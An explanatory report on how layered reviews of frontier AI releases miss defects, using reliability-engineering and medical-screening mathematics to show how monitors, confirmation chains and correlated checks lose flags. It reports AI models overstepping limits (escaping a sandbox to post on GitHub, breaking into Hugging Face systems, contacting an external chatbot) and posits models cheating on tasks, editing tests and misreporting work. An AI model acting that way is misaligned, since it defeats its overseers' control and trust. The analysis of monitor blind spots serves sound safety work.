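# Residual Miss Rates in Layered Reviews of AI Model Releases

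## How AI release reviews are layered, and what a miss rate measures

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, check each one many times between the start of training and public release. Programs filter the training material, AI monitors watch the model as it trains, staff test it and then use it themselves, outside experts examine parts of it, and a committee weighs the results. These checks are meant to find defects, such as harmful behaviour by the model, a faulty training task or a safeguard left switched off.

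Every check misses some defects. The residual miss rate is the share of real defects that are still undetected, or that a reviewer has dismissed, after the last check. It depends on how good each check is and how the checks are connected. The same three checks can have a residual miss rate of either 1 in 500 or more than 1 in 3, depending on what happens to an item after the first check.

### From training to release

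OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is an unusually full account of the company's review sequence. It divides a model's life into three phases: research, internal deployment (employees use the model for real work) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it enters the next phase.

Four layers of protection apply in all three phases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary of the document, lists them as alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), security and sandboxing (limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach), blocking safeguards (classifiers that stop dangerous requests or actions), and monitoring with a response. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert staff in time to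 intervene. Alignment training makes defects rarer, and a sandbox limits the damage they can do. Classifiers and monitors are the layers that find defects, and they have a miss rate because they must recognise a bad action when it occurs.

The first thing to check in the research phase is the training material. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a task has a loophole, the model can score well by exploiting it, and training then reinforces the exploit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines also recommend that both AI agents and people review the training datasets, according to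 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These recommendations are weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone reviews the tasks today.

While the model trains, monitors (programs or models that flag suspect behaviour) read its transcripts, which record its inputs, reasoning text, actions and outputs in each session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (classifiers that read the model's internal state), a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the reviewer models look at reasoning and tool use, and the investigative agents can read a full transcript and judge whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI says the system covers all its frontier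 reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with employees' use of Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI tests a model's behaviour before employees get it for ordinary work. Some tests probe for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction, while others replay records of past Codex sessions to see what the new model tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds adversarial auditing, a stress test in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises Anthropic research from November 2026 on two known weaknesses of automated tests: a model may refuse a harmful request once and comply after several follow-up questions, and an AI judge may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Developers therefore also have staff, subject experts or contractors read transcripts,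 though people can read only a fraction of them. 日本時事新聞 notes that a great many actions in training go ahead without anyone reviewing them individually.

Internal use is a check because real work produces situations that test designers didn't think of. In July 2026, OpenAI suspended employees' access to a model it had built for long autonomous tasks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, researchers had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging tool. The model spent over an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Pre-deployment tests had missed this tendency.

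For a public release, OpenAI adds more evaluations, automated attacks on the safeguards, a second review of warnings from internal use and, for its most capable models, third-party tests. It has also begun placing outside assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of their work examines the checks as well as the model. Apollo will assess whether existing safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains of "very narrow scopes to their access" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new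 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The Safety Advisory Group is a team of OpenAI's safety leaders from several departments. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The November 2026 account describes a less definite role, in which the group "may" review the determinations at each phase. Its members mainly judge reports, so a defect that no earlier check recorded is unlikely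 to reach them.

### Counting what a check misses

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a defect, and a single monitor examines 8,000 of the transcripts. These numbers are invented.

| | With a defect | Without a defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 72 | 396 | 468 |
| Examined, not flagged | 8 | 7,524 | 7,532 |
| Not examined | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
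| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of relevant items that the monitor examines, here 80%. Recall is the share of defects in those items that it flags, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 8 of 80, or 10%. A false alarm is a flag on an item that has no defect. The monitor raises 396 false alarms, which is 5% of the 7,920 defect-free transcripts it examines.

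The developer could truthfully report a recall of 90% while 28 of the 100 defects go undetected, eight because the monitor failed to flag them and 20 because it never examined them. Only 72 of the 468 flags, about 15%, point to a real defect. The monitor wrongly flags one sound transcript in twenty, but sound transcripts far outnumber defective ones. The staff can see only the top row, the flagged transcripts, which they can read to sort real defects from false alarms. No log lists the other 28 defects, so measuring recall takes a separate exercise, such as planting known defects among the transcripts.

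### The any-flag rule and the confirmation chain

A stage is one check in a review. Under an any-flag rule, every stage examines every item and any one flag is enough to act, so a defect survives only if every stage misses it. If three stages have recalls r₁, r₂ and r₃ and their misses are independent, the residual miss rate is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃). Recalls of 90%, 80% and 90% give 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

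In a confirmation chain, each stage examines only what the previous stage flagged, and a defect counts as found only if the first stage flags it and every later stage upholds the flag. The share found is r₁ × r₂ × r₃ = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so the chain misses 35.2% of defects.

| Stages in use | Missed, any-flag rule | Missed, confirmation chain |
|---|---|---|
| First only (recall 90%) | 10% | 10% |
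| First and second (80%) | 2% | 28% |
| All three (90%) | 0.2% | 35.2% |

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. Under the any-flag rule, a new stage multiplies the misses by a factor no greater than one, so it can never raise the miss rate. In a chain, a new confirming stage multiplies the finds by such a factor, so it can never lower the miss rate. Adding a layer of review can therefore improve or reduce recall, depending on which arrangement the developer uses.

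The 35.2% figure does not require the stages to be independent, because it is calculated from conditional recalls. The 80%, for instance, is the share of real defects flagged by the first stage that the second stage upholds. The 0.2% figure does require independence, so if the stages tend to miss the same defects, the true figure is higher, possibly as high as 10%. Conditional recall in a chain can also be low without carelessness, since a later reviewer may ask whether the harm was severe where the earlier one asked whether the model broke a rule.

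The main reason to build a chain is to reduce false alarms. If the review covers all 9,900 sound transcripts in the example, and each of the three stages independently flags 5% of the sound transcripts it reads, the any-flag rule produces about 1,400 false alarms and the chain about one. A developer that halts a training run or delays a release at every flag would struggle to work under the any-flag rule. A chain also costs less, because a cheap stage can scan everything and leave only a small remainder for expensive reading.

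Real reviews mix the two. OpenAI's four layers together resemble an any-flag arrangement, since one working layer is supposed to be enough, but its monitoring looks more like a chain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect every token (the small unit of text that a model produces at each step) and escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which pass likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff. To the extent that the investigators receive only what the classifiers escalate, later steps in the chain cannot catch what the classifiers miss.

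The linking rule strongly affects how many defects that system misses. Staff must pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An unresolved alert therefore counts as upheld, and the last stage misses a defect only when somebody wrongly clears the alert. If work instead continued until somebody confirmed the problem, every slow or undecided review would add to the misses.

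### What the Swiss cheese model leaves out

James Reason of the University of Manchester set out the common model of layered defences in 1990 to explain accidents in complex systems. The model treats each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for weaknesses that shift and change size over time. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through. Safety specialists in aviation, health care and oil drilling have used the model widely, and "defence in depth" in computer security uses the same idea.

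The Swiss cheese model shows that several imperfect defences can do better than one, and that failures occur when their holes line up. It assigns no probabilities to the holes, so it cannot be used to work out whether three slices leave a miss rate of 0.2% or 10%. It also assumes the any-flag rule, under which a hazard must get past every slice to be missed. In a confirmation chain, the alarm must get through every slice, so each added reviewer is another chance to lose it. Applying the model to such a chain would wrongly suggest that adding reviewers lowers the miss rate.

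### One transcript or a whole model

A miss rate also needs a unit. So far the unit has been a defect in one transcript, but a release review produces a decision about a whole model, and the error rate for those decisions can be very different from the miss rate for defects.

If five test transcripts show the same bad behaviour, and the chain above misses each one independently at its residual rate of 35.2%, the chance that it misses all five is 0.352⁵, or about 0.5%. One confirmed case might be enough for staff to investigate the model, so a review that misses many individual transcripts can still be decent at flagging models that need investigation. Independence is doubtful here, however, because the five transcripts show similar behaviour, and a monitor that misses the first may well miss the rest. The chance of missing all five would then rise towards 35%.

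For monitoring during training, the single transcript is often what matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When one episode can do that kind of damage, flagging the next one is a poor substitute for catching the first. Timing also matters. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run sent a question to an external chatbot through a fault in the network settings. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. By the definitions above, this is a successful detection, even though the agent had already contacted the chatbot.

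Reviewers can also make a wrong decision about a model without missing any transcript. A committee may know about a defect and judge it tolerable, or the tests may never have elicited the problem behaviour. The latter could be what happened with the long-task model of July 2026, which was not ready for internal use even though the readers of its test transcripts may have caught every problem in them. A false alarm can also hold back a sound model.

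Even within testing, developers choose whether to judge single replies or whole conversations. Kumari reports that Anthropic recommends judging whole conversations and fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in one. This is an any-flag rule across the turns of a conversation, and a model that looks safe reply by reply can do much worse under it. A developer can collect thousands of transcripts for each model, but it releases only a few frontier models a year, far too few to estimate the rate of wrong release decisions precisely.

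## Calculating combined misses when checks fail on the same defects

The 0.2% residual miss rate for three stages under the any-flag rule came from multiplying their miss rates of 10%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying requires the stages to be independent, which means that knowing one stage missed a defect must not change the chance that another missed it too. Two monitors that run on the same language model and read the same transcripts, for example, are unlikely to be independent, because a defect subtle enough to get past one will probably get past the other.

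Reliability engineers encountered this problem decades ago in aircraft software and nuclear plants, and they developed most of the useful mathematics for it. That mathematics applies to stages that all examine the same items.

### Limits that hold without independence

A defect that gets past every stage must get past the best one, so the joint miss rate (the share of defects that all the stages miss) can't exceed the smallest single miss rate. Eslamimehr (2026) proves this in *SAGE*, a proposal for layered safeguards on generative AI, and gives the product of the stages' miss rates as a tighter bound when the stages are independent. For the three stages, the upper bound without independence is 10%, fifty times the product. The joint miss rate reaches 10% if the first and third stages miss exactly the same defects and the second misses all of those and some others.

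At the other extreme, the stages miss different defects, and the joint rate is zero. This is impossible when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. Stages that miss 60% and 70% of defects, for example, must both miss at least 30% of them. With the low miss rates that developers hope for, the joint rate can be zero, so the single rates alone only place it between 0% and 10%.

For two stages, one more number settles it. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

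joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the joint miss rate is 2% + 12% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two stages' misses. Even a correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6%, nearly three times the 2% expected if the misses were independent. The correlation can't exceed about 0.67 here, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two stages' rates, 10%. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the two miss rates.

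### Why separately built checks still miss the same defects

In the 1980s, engineers who wanted flight software to survive programming errors had separate teams write versions of a program to one specification, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why engineers shouldn't count on this, even if the teams never speak to each other. The argument also applies to release reviews, with checks in place of programs and defects in place of inputs.

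Its main quantity is the difficulty of a defect, written θ. Imagine all the monitors that a developer might have built by the same method. The difficulty of a defect is the share of those monitors that would miss it, so a defect that eight in ten would miss has a difficulty of 0.8. Nobody could ever list this population of possible monitors, but the idea is enough for the derivation:

1. Take one particular defect. Two monitors built separately by the same method each miss it with probability θ, and for this defect their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability θ².
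2. In practice nobody knows which defect will turn up next, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all defects, E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second measures how much difficulty varies from defect to defect, and it can't be negative. Multiplying the rates therefore understates the joint miss rate unless every defect is equally hard to find, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They also gave an example with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, when independence would give 25%.

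The gap between the actual combined miss rate and the product of the individual rates is much wider when defects vary more in difficulty. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of easy defects, which make up 80% of the total, and 80% of hard ones, which make up the rest. It then misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of all defects. If two such monitors miss defects independently within each group, both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13% of all defects. This is the 4% product plus 9%, the variance in the miss rate across defects.

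| Similar checks | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses with easy and hard defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.25% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 8.2% |

Out of 100 defects, the first monitor misses 4 easy ones and 16 hard ones. The second catches nearly all of the 4 but only about 3 of the 16. A defect that the first monitor misses is therefore probably hard, and the chance that the second misses it too rises from 20% to 65%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) makes the same inference, in more formal terms, about the pumps of an emergency cooling system. If one pump has failed to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps, and the other is more likely to fail too.

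The second monitor removes about a third of the misses, and each similar one after that removes only about a fifth of what is left. The developer would need 14 monitors to get below 1%, but only 3 if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for software. They calculated that getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with 5 if the versions failed independently. They had to assume a distribution of difficulty, since nobody had measured one, and they also assumed that the versions decide by majority vote.

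The voting assumption matters more than it might seem. If the monitors in the example voted, three of them would miss 18.5% of defects and five would miss 18.9%. Most monitors miss a hard defect, so a larger vote makes the wrong verdict more certain. The any-flag case, which the table follows, is the one that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through for a reactor protection system in which either of two channels can shut down the plant. In their small invented example, with five possible inputs and four possible programs, the joint failure rate is about 110 times the product. (In a confirmation chain the variance helps, because reviewers who agree about the easy defects uphold more of each other's correct flags.)

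*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a paper on checks that screen the actions of AI agents, converts the observed joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the single-layer miss rates. In the example, two monitors are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, in line with what Yang measured for pairs of AI judges, and three are equivalent to 1.4.

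The variance is rarely available because estimating the difficulty of each defect would take many separately built monitors, all run on the same known defects. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that a real project would ever have that many. A developer with two monitors can still run both on a set of seeded defects and count how many both miss. That count applies to those two monitors and those defects, while the formula describes the average over all pairs that the developer might have built. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions can have no failures in common even though pairs share some on average.

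### Pairing different kinds of check

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differed only by chance. In practice an engineer can make them differ on purpose, for instance by requiring another programming language or testing method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. A defect now has difficulty θ_A for checks of kind A and θ_B for checks of kind B, and

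joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the defects that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the joint miss rate is lower than the product of their separate miss rates. Both models were first applied to redundant programs. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies closely related mathematics to several fault-finding methods used together, which is closer to a release review.

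Take the same first monitor, which misses 5% of easy defects and 80% of hard ones, and add one of five possible second checks.

| Second check | Easy defects it misses | Hard defects it misses | Misses alone | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another monitor of the same kind | 5% | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Somewhat different | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Opposite strengths | 25% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| Narrow specialist | 100% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
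| Weaker specialist | 100% | 60% | 92% | 13.6% |

The first three candidates each miss 20% of defects, so the developer can't tell them apart by testing each alone. When paired with the first monitor, the candidate with opposite strengths leaves 1% of defects uncaught, compared with 13% for the candidate of the same kind. Its misses have a covariance of −3 percentage points with the first monitor's, which lowers the combined miss rate from 4%, the product of the two individual rates, to 1%.

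The narrow specialist is a better second check than another copy of the first monitor, even though it misses 90% of all defects and would look useless in a comparison of individual miss rates. It finds half of the hard defects, which account for most of the remaining misses. The weaker specialist finds slightly fewer of them and is a worse second check than the copy, although its covariance with the first monitor is also negative. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers that a very different method can be so unreliable that a second product of the better method would have been the safer choice. However, two mediocre methods with different blind spots may beat a pair drawn from the best ones.

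Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two software experiments, and one was positive and the other negative. Littlewood and colleagues describe negative covariance as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. There is even less basis for assuming it in a release review, since the same features could plausibly make a defect hard for both a program and a tired person to catch, such as a harm that emerges only gradually over a long session.

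Combining different checks can reduce misses even when their covariance is positive. The somewhat different check in the table has a covariance of +6 points with the first monitor, and the pair misses 10%, while two monitors of the first kind miss 13%. Two copies of the somewhat different check would miss only 8%, less than the mixed pair. Mixing guarantees only that the pair does no worse than the worse of the two same-kind pairs. Littlewood calls two checks with identical difficulty the worst case, and mixing indeed can't hurt if both kinds would do equally well in same-kind pairs. Under similar conditions, Littlewood and Miller proved that a designer building five checks from three available methods should spread them as evenly as possible, two, two and one. This result applies to any-flag systems, and diversity can make things worse under majority voting.

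Checks can also become less diverse after they are built. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Something similar could happen if a developer tunes every monitor on the same past incidents. Each monitor would improve, but the defects it still missed would increasingly be ones the other monitors missed too.

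### One failure that disables every check

A single event can also make several stages fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if a logging fault deletes the tool calls from every transcript, every monitor that reads those transcripts will miss the defects in the tool calls, however different the monitors are.

Eslamimehr gives a bound for it. Let γ be the probability of the shared failure, and suppose that without it the stages miss defects independently at rates ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. Even if every stage misses every defect during the shared failure,

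joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂ε₃.

For three stages with miss rates of 10% and a 2% chance of shared failure, the bound on the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. A fourth 10% stage lowers the bound to 2.01%, but neither adding more stages nor making the existing ones more accurate can lower it below 2%. To certify a joint miss rate under 1% on these assumptions, a developer would first have to make the shared failure rarer, perhaps by having some stages use different training data, models, rulebooks or infrastructure.

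This is a ceiling on the joint miss rate, and the real figure could be lower if some stages keep working during the shared failure. But it assumes that the stages miss defects independently the rest of the time, which Eckhardt and Lee's argument gives good reason to doubt. With a 2% chance of shared failure, three monitors that each miss 20% of defects would have a bound of 2.8%. If their 20% comes from the mixture of easy and hard defects described earlier, the figure is 12%. Most of that 12% comes from ordinary hard defects that each monitor is likely to miss on its own.

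The two models are closely related, because a shared failure that makes every stage miss the same defects is mathematically a group of defects with a difficulty of 1. Each new check still has some chance of finding hard defects with a difficulty of 0.8, so the joint miss rate in the earlier table keeps falling, though slowly. When the difficulty is 1, new checks have no chance of finding the defects, and the rate stops falling.

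Hardware engineers often summarise common causes in one number, the beta factor, which is the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. Littlewood cites engineering data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. If those figures applied to two monitors with 10% miss rates, common causes alone would produce joint misses of between 0.7% and 4%, but there is no particular reason why they should apply. Littlewood also questions whether the factor stays constant as components improve, though he found little hard evidence either way. It would rise if engineers mostly removed the faults peculiar to one channel, because common causes would then account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

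### Which alignment techniques might fail together

For most AI safeguards, nobody has the numbers to put into these formulas. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) instead uses argument and published research to assess which techniques are vulnerable to the same conditions. It starts from the contrast between independence and complete dependence. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

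Dung and Mai study alignment techniques and leave aside monitoring and safety evaluations, so their paper concerns whether defects arise more than whether a review finds them. Their method could still be used on review stages. They say they know of no earlier work devoted to shared failure modes in AI safety.

They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing to provide safety. They chose seven:

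- the technique costs more than developers are willing or able to pay (a high "safety tax");
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training, such as practice at writing insecure code, produces broadly bad behaviour (emergent misalignment);
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
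- a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai then judged whether each of seven techniques is vulnerable to each condition.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes marked |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
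| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| AI debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

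The three cheapest training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, share five failure modes, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them together is risky. They see promise in Scientist AI and iterated amplification but expect both to be expensive, and suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them. They also recommend studying the combination of debate and representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in their table that clearly makes both fail. It affects every technique except Scientist AI.

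None of the 49 entries is a failure rate, and the paper has no measured joint failure rate for any pair of techniques. Some entries are supported by experiments. Researchers have shown that models trained with standard alignment techniques, including RLHF, can become broadly misaligned after being trained to write insecure code, so the entry for RLHF and emergent misalignment is well supported. For RLAIF, Dung and Mai infer the same result because the training is similar. Their case that a human judge could eventually lose track of a debate between superhuman AIs rests partly on an analogy with gorillas judging a debate between people. They know of no state-of-the-art system trained with iterated amplification.

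Even as judgements, the entries aren't entirely consistent. The table marks deception and collusion as not being failure modes of iterated amplification, but according to the text it may be prone to both. Counting them would raise its failure modes from two to four, and it would no longer be among the least vulnerable techniques. The table marks extreme capabilities as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text calls them a failure mode. For representation engineering, one passage of the text treats dangerous generalisation as a key failure mode, and a later one implies that the technique avoids it.

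More basically, the number of failure modes two techniques share doesn't determine how correlated their failures are. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a shared failure mode is a condition in which both techniques have a raised difficulty, which increases the covariance. The size of the increase depends on how often the condition occurs and how likely each technique is to fail when it does. Two techniques that share five rare failure modes could seldom fail together, while two that share a single common one could fail together often. The safety tax also differs in kind from the other failure modes, because adding a cheap technique doesn't restore the protection of an expensive one that the developer has decided not to use.

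Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and present it as a proof of concept, which seems about right. It provides a good list of hypotheses about where dependence might come from, but no correlation to use in the formulas.

### Why a dependent check can still be worth adding

Dependence reduces the benefit of a second check but seldom removes it. In the example with easy and hard defects, going from one monitor to three cuts the joint miss rate from 20% to about 10%. Three independent monitors would cut it to 0.8%, but the developer still catches about half of the defects that a single monitor would miss. A second check of the same kind adds nothing only if every defect is either certain to be missed or certain to be caught.

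Software experiments show the same pattern. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the results overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, and critics of redundant software have often cited them for that reason. But in the same data, three-version systems that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. In another experiment, a two-version system masked about 70% of the failures that the primary version would have had alone. These are averages for conventional software, and some of Knight and Leveson's three-version systems did considerably worse than some of the single versions.

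A second monitor also limits the damage if the first turns out to be unusually bad, which a developer can't always detect. Littlewood and colleagues make this argument for software, where the same development process can produce very uneven results.

It is harder to say whether a second check is the best use of the money. To get from 20% to 13% with a single monitor, the developer in the example would have to cut its miss rate on hard defects from 80% to 45%, which may cost more or less than building another monitor. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to settle the equivalent question for software, even after years of industrial use. It is clearer that a second check should look for hard defects. After two similar monitors have examined everything, more than 98% of the defects both have missed are hard, so the value of a third check depends almost entirely on how many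 of those it can find.

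## How defects are lost when later stages apply different criteria

The formulas for shared misses assume that every check covers every item. In a confirmation chain, a later stage reviews only what an earlier one passed on, and often applies a different criterion. The chain can therefore lose most of the defects even if every stage applies its own criterion without error.

### The recall of a whole chain

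For a chain of three stages,

overall recall = coverage × r₁ × r₂|₁ × r₃|₁,₂.

Coverage here counts only defective transcripts. The last two factors are conditional recalls: r₂|₁ is the share of stage one's true flags that stage two upholds, and r₃|₁,₂ is the share of those upheld flags that stage three also upholds.

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 transcripts contain a defect. The model cheats on a task in 600, oversteps its permissions in 300, and gives a misleading report of its work in 100. The monitor reads them all and looks for broken rules. Staff then review its flags and uphold only those that involve severe harm.

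| Defect | Transcripts | Monitor flags | Staff uphold | Found if staff upheld 90% of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | 600 | 540 (90%) | 108 (20%) | 486 |
| Overstepping permission | 300 | 180 (60%) | 144 (80%) | 162 |
| Misleading report | 100 | 30 (30%) | 15 (50%) | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 267 (35.6%) | 675 |

The chain finds 0.75 × 0.356 = 26.7% of the defects and misses about 73%. If staff had upheld 90% of all true flags, the chain would have missed 32.5%. The change of question accounts for 408 of the missed defects, many more than the 250 that the monitor missed. If the monitor had read only 80% of the transcripts, and the unread transcripts had contained the same mix of defects, overall recall would have dropped to 21.4%.

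The confirmed defects also misrepresent the model's behavior. The model cheats twice as often as it oversteps permission, but more than half of the 267 confirmed defects involve overstepping permission. A committee that saw only those defects would take overstepping for the model's main problem.

### Why a stage's own test score doesn't fit the formula

Developers can test a stage alone on labelled examples, but the resulting score is not a conditional recall. In the example, the staff uphold 20% of cheating cases, 80% of overstepping cases and 50% of misleading reports. At these same rates, they would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind and 41% on the original 1,000 transcripts. They score only 35.6% on what the monitor sends them, because 72% of its true flags are for cheating.

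The labels in a test set can make a score more misleading than the mix of cases can. If whoever built the set labelled only severe harms as positives, the same staff might score 95%. That score would accurately measure how well they recognise severe harm, but not how often they dismiss cheating.

Even when both stages answer the same question, the items that reach the later stage differ in difficulty from the full set. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, modelled a cancer trial in which women have an MRI scan after a negative mammogram. They assumed that out of every 100 cancers, mammography finds 69, MRI would find 86, and both miss 9. MRI then finds 22 of the 31 cancers that mammography missed, or 71%, and would find 64 of the other 69, or 93%. MRI's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) is therefore 71%, 86% or 93%, depending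 on which women have the scan. Ringham and colleagues warn against comparing a conditional figure, such as the 71%, with a stand-alone one, such as the 86%.

An investigator running that trial wouldn't see the 71% either. Women with two negative results seldom have a biopsy, so most of the 9 cancers that both tests miss are never counted. In the model, only a tenth of them are confirmed, so MRI appears to find 22 of 22.9 cancers, or 96%. A developer that calculates recall from confirmed defects alone will overstate it for the same reason.

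Running both stages on the same set of known defects, as for joint misses, gives the conditional recall directly. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, ask medical researchers to publish cross-tabulated results of this kind. Few people have the data unless it is published. Test manufacturers typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, which is one reason analysts so often assume independence.

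### How a chain loses a true flag

The staff in the example lose true flags by applying a narrower criterion. Something similar could happen in OpenAI's monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes separate security and alignment investigators with different purposes. The security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. If a flag about a misleading report went only to them, they could reasonably dismiss it.

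A large breast screening study measured what a confirming stage removes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 45,602 women from two English centres and replaced the second human reader of each mammogram with an AI tool. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated every disagreement and any other cases that required arbitration under each centre's rules. The researchers counted 723 cancers, including those that surfaced over the next 39 months.

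| Cancers | Flagged by either reader | Still flagged after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Found from symptoms between screenings | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the human and the AI tool together flagged about ten percentage points more cancers than two human readers had, but afterwards the advantage was only 1.2 points. The arbitrators formally answered the same question as the readers, whether to call the woman back, but they seem to have wanted clearer evidence, and the cancers that nobody had originally diagnosed were most affected. Arbitration also cut the share of healthy women called back from 11.8% to 3.2%, or about 33 fewer false alarms for each cancer lost.

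A reviewer can also acknowledge an event but classify it as harmless. Suppose a model edits the tests that check its code, and a reviewer records this as a fault in the test environment. Engineers may repair the fault, but anyone who later searches the log for cheating won't find the case. These labels often determine who reads a flag next. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns a category and a severity level before it alerts a team. An error at that step could send a real defect to the wrong people.

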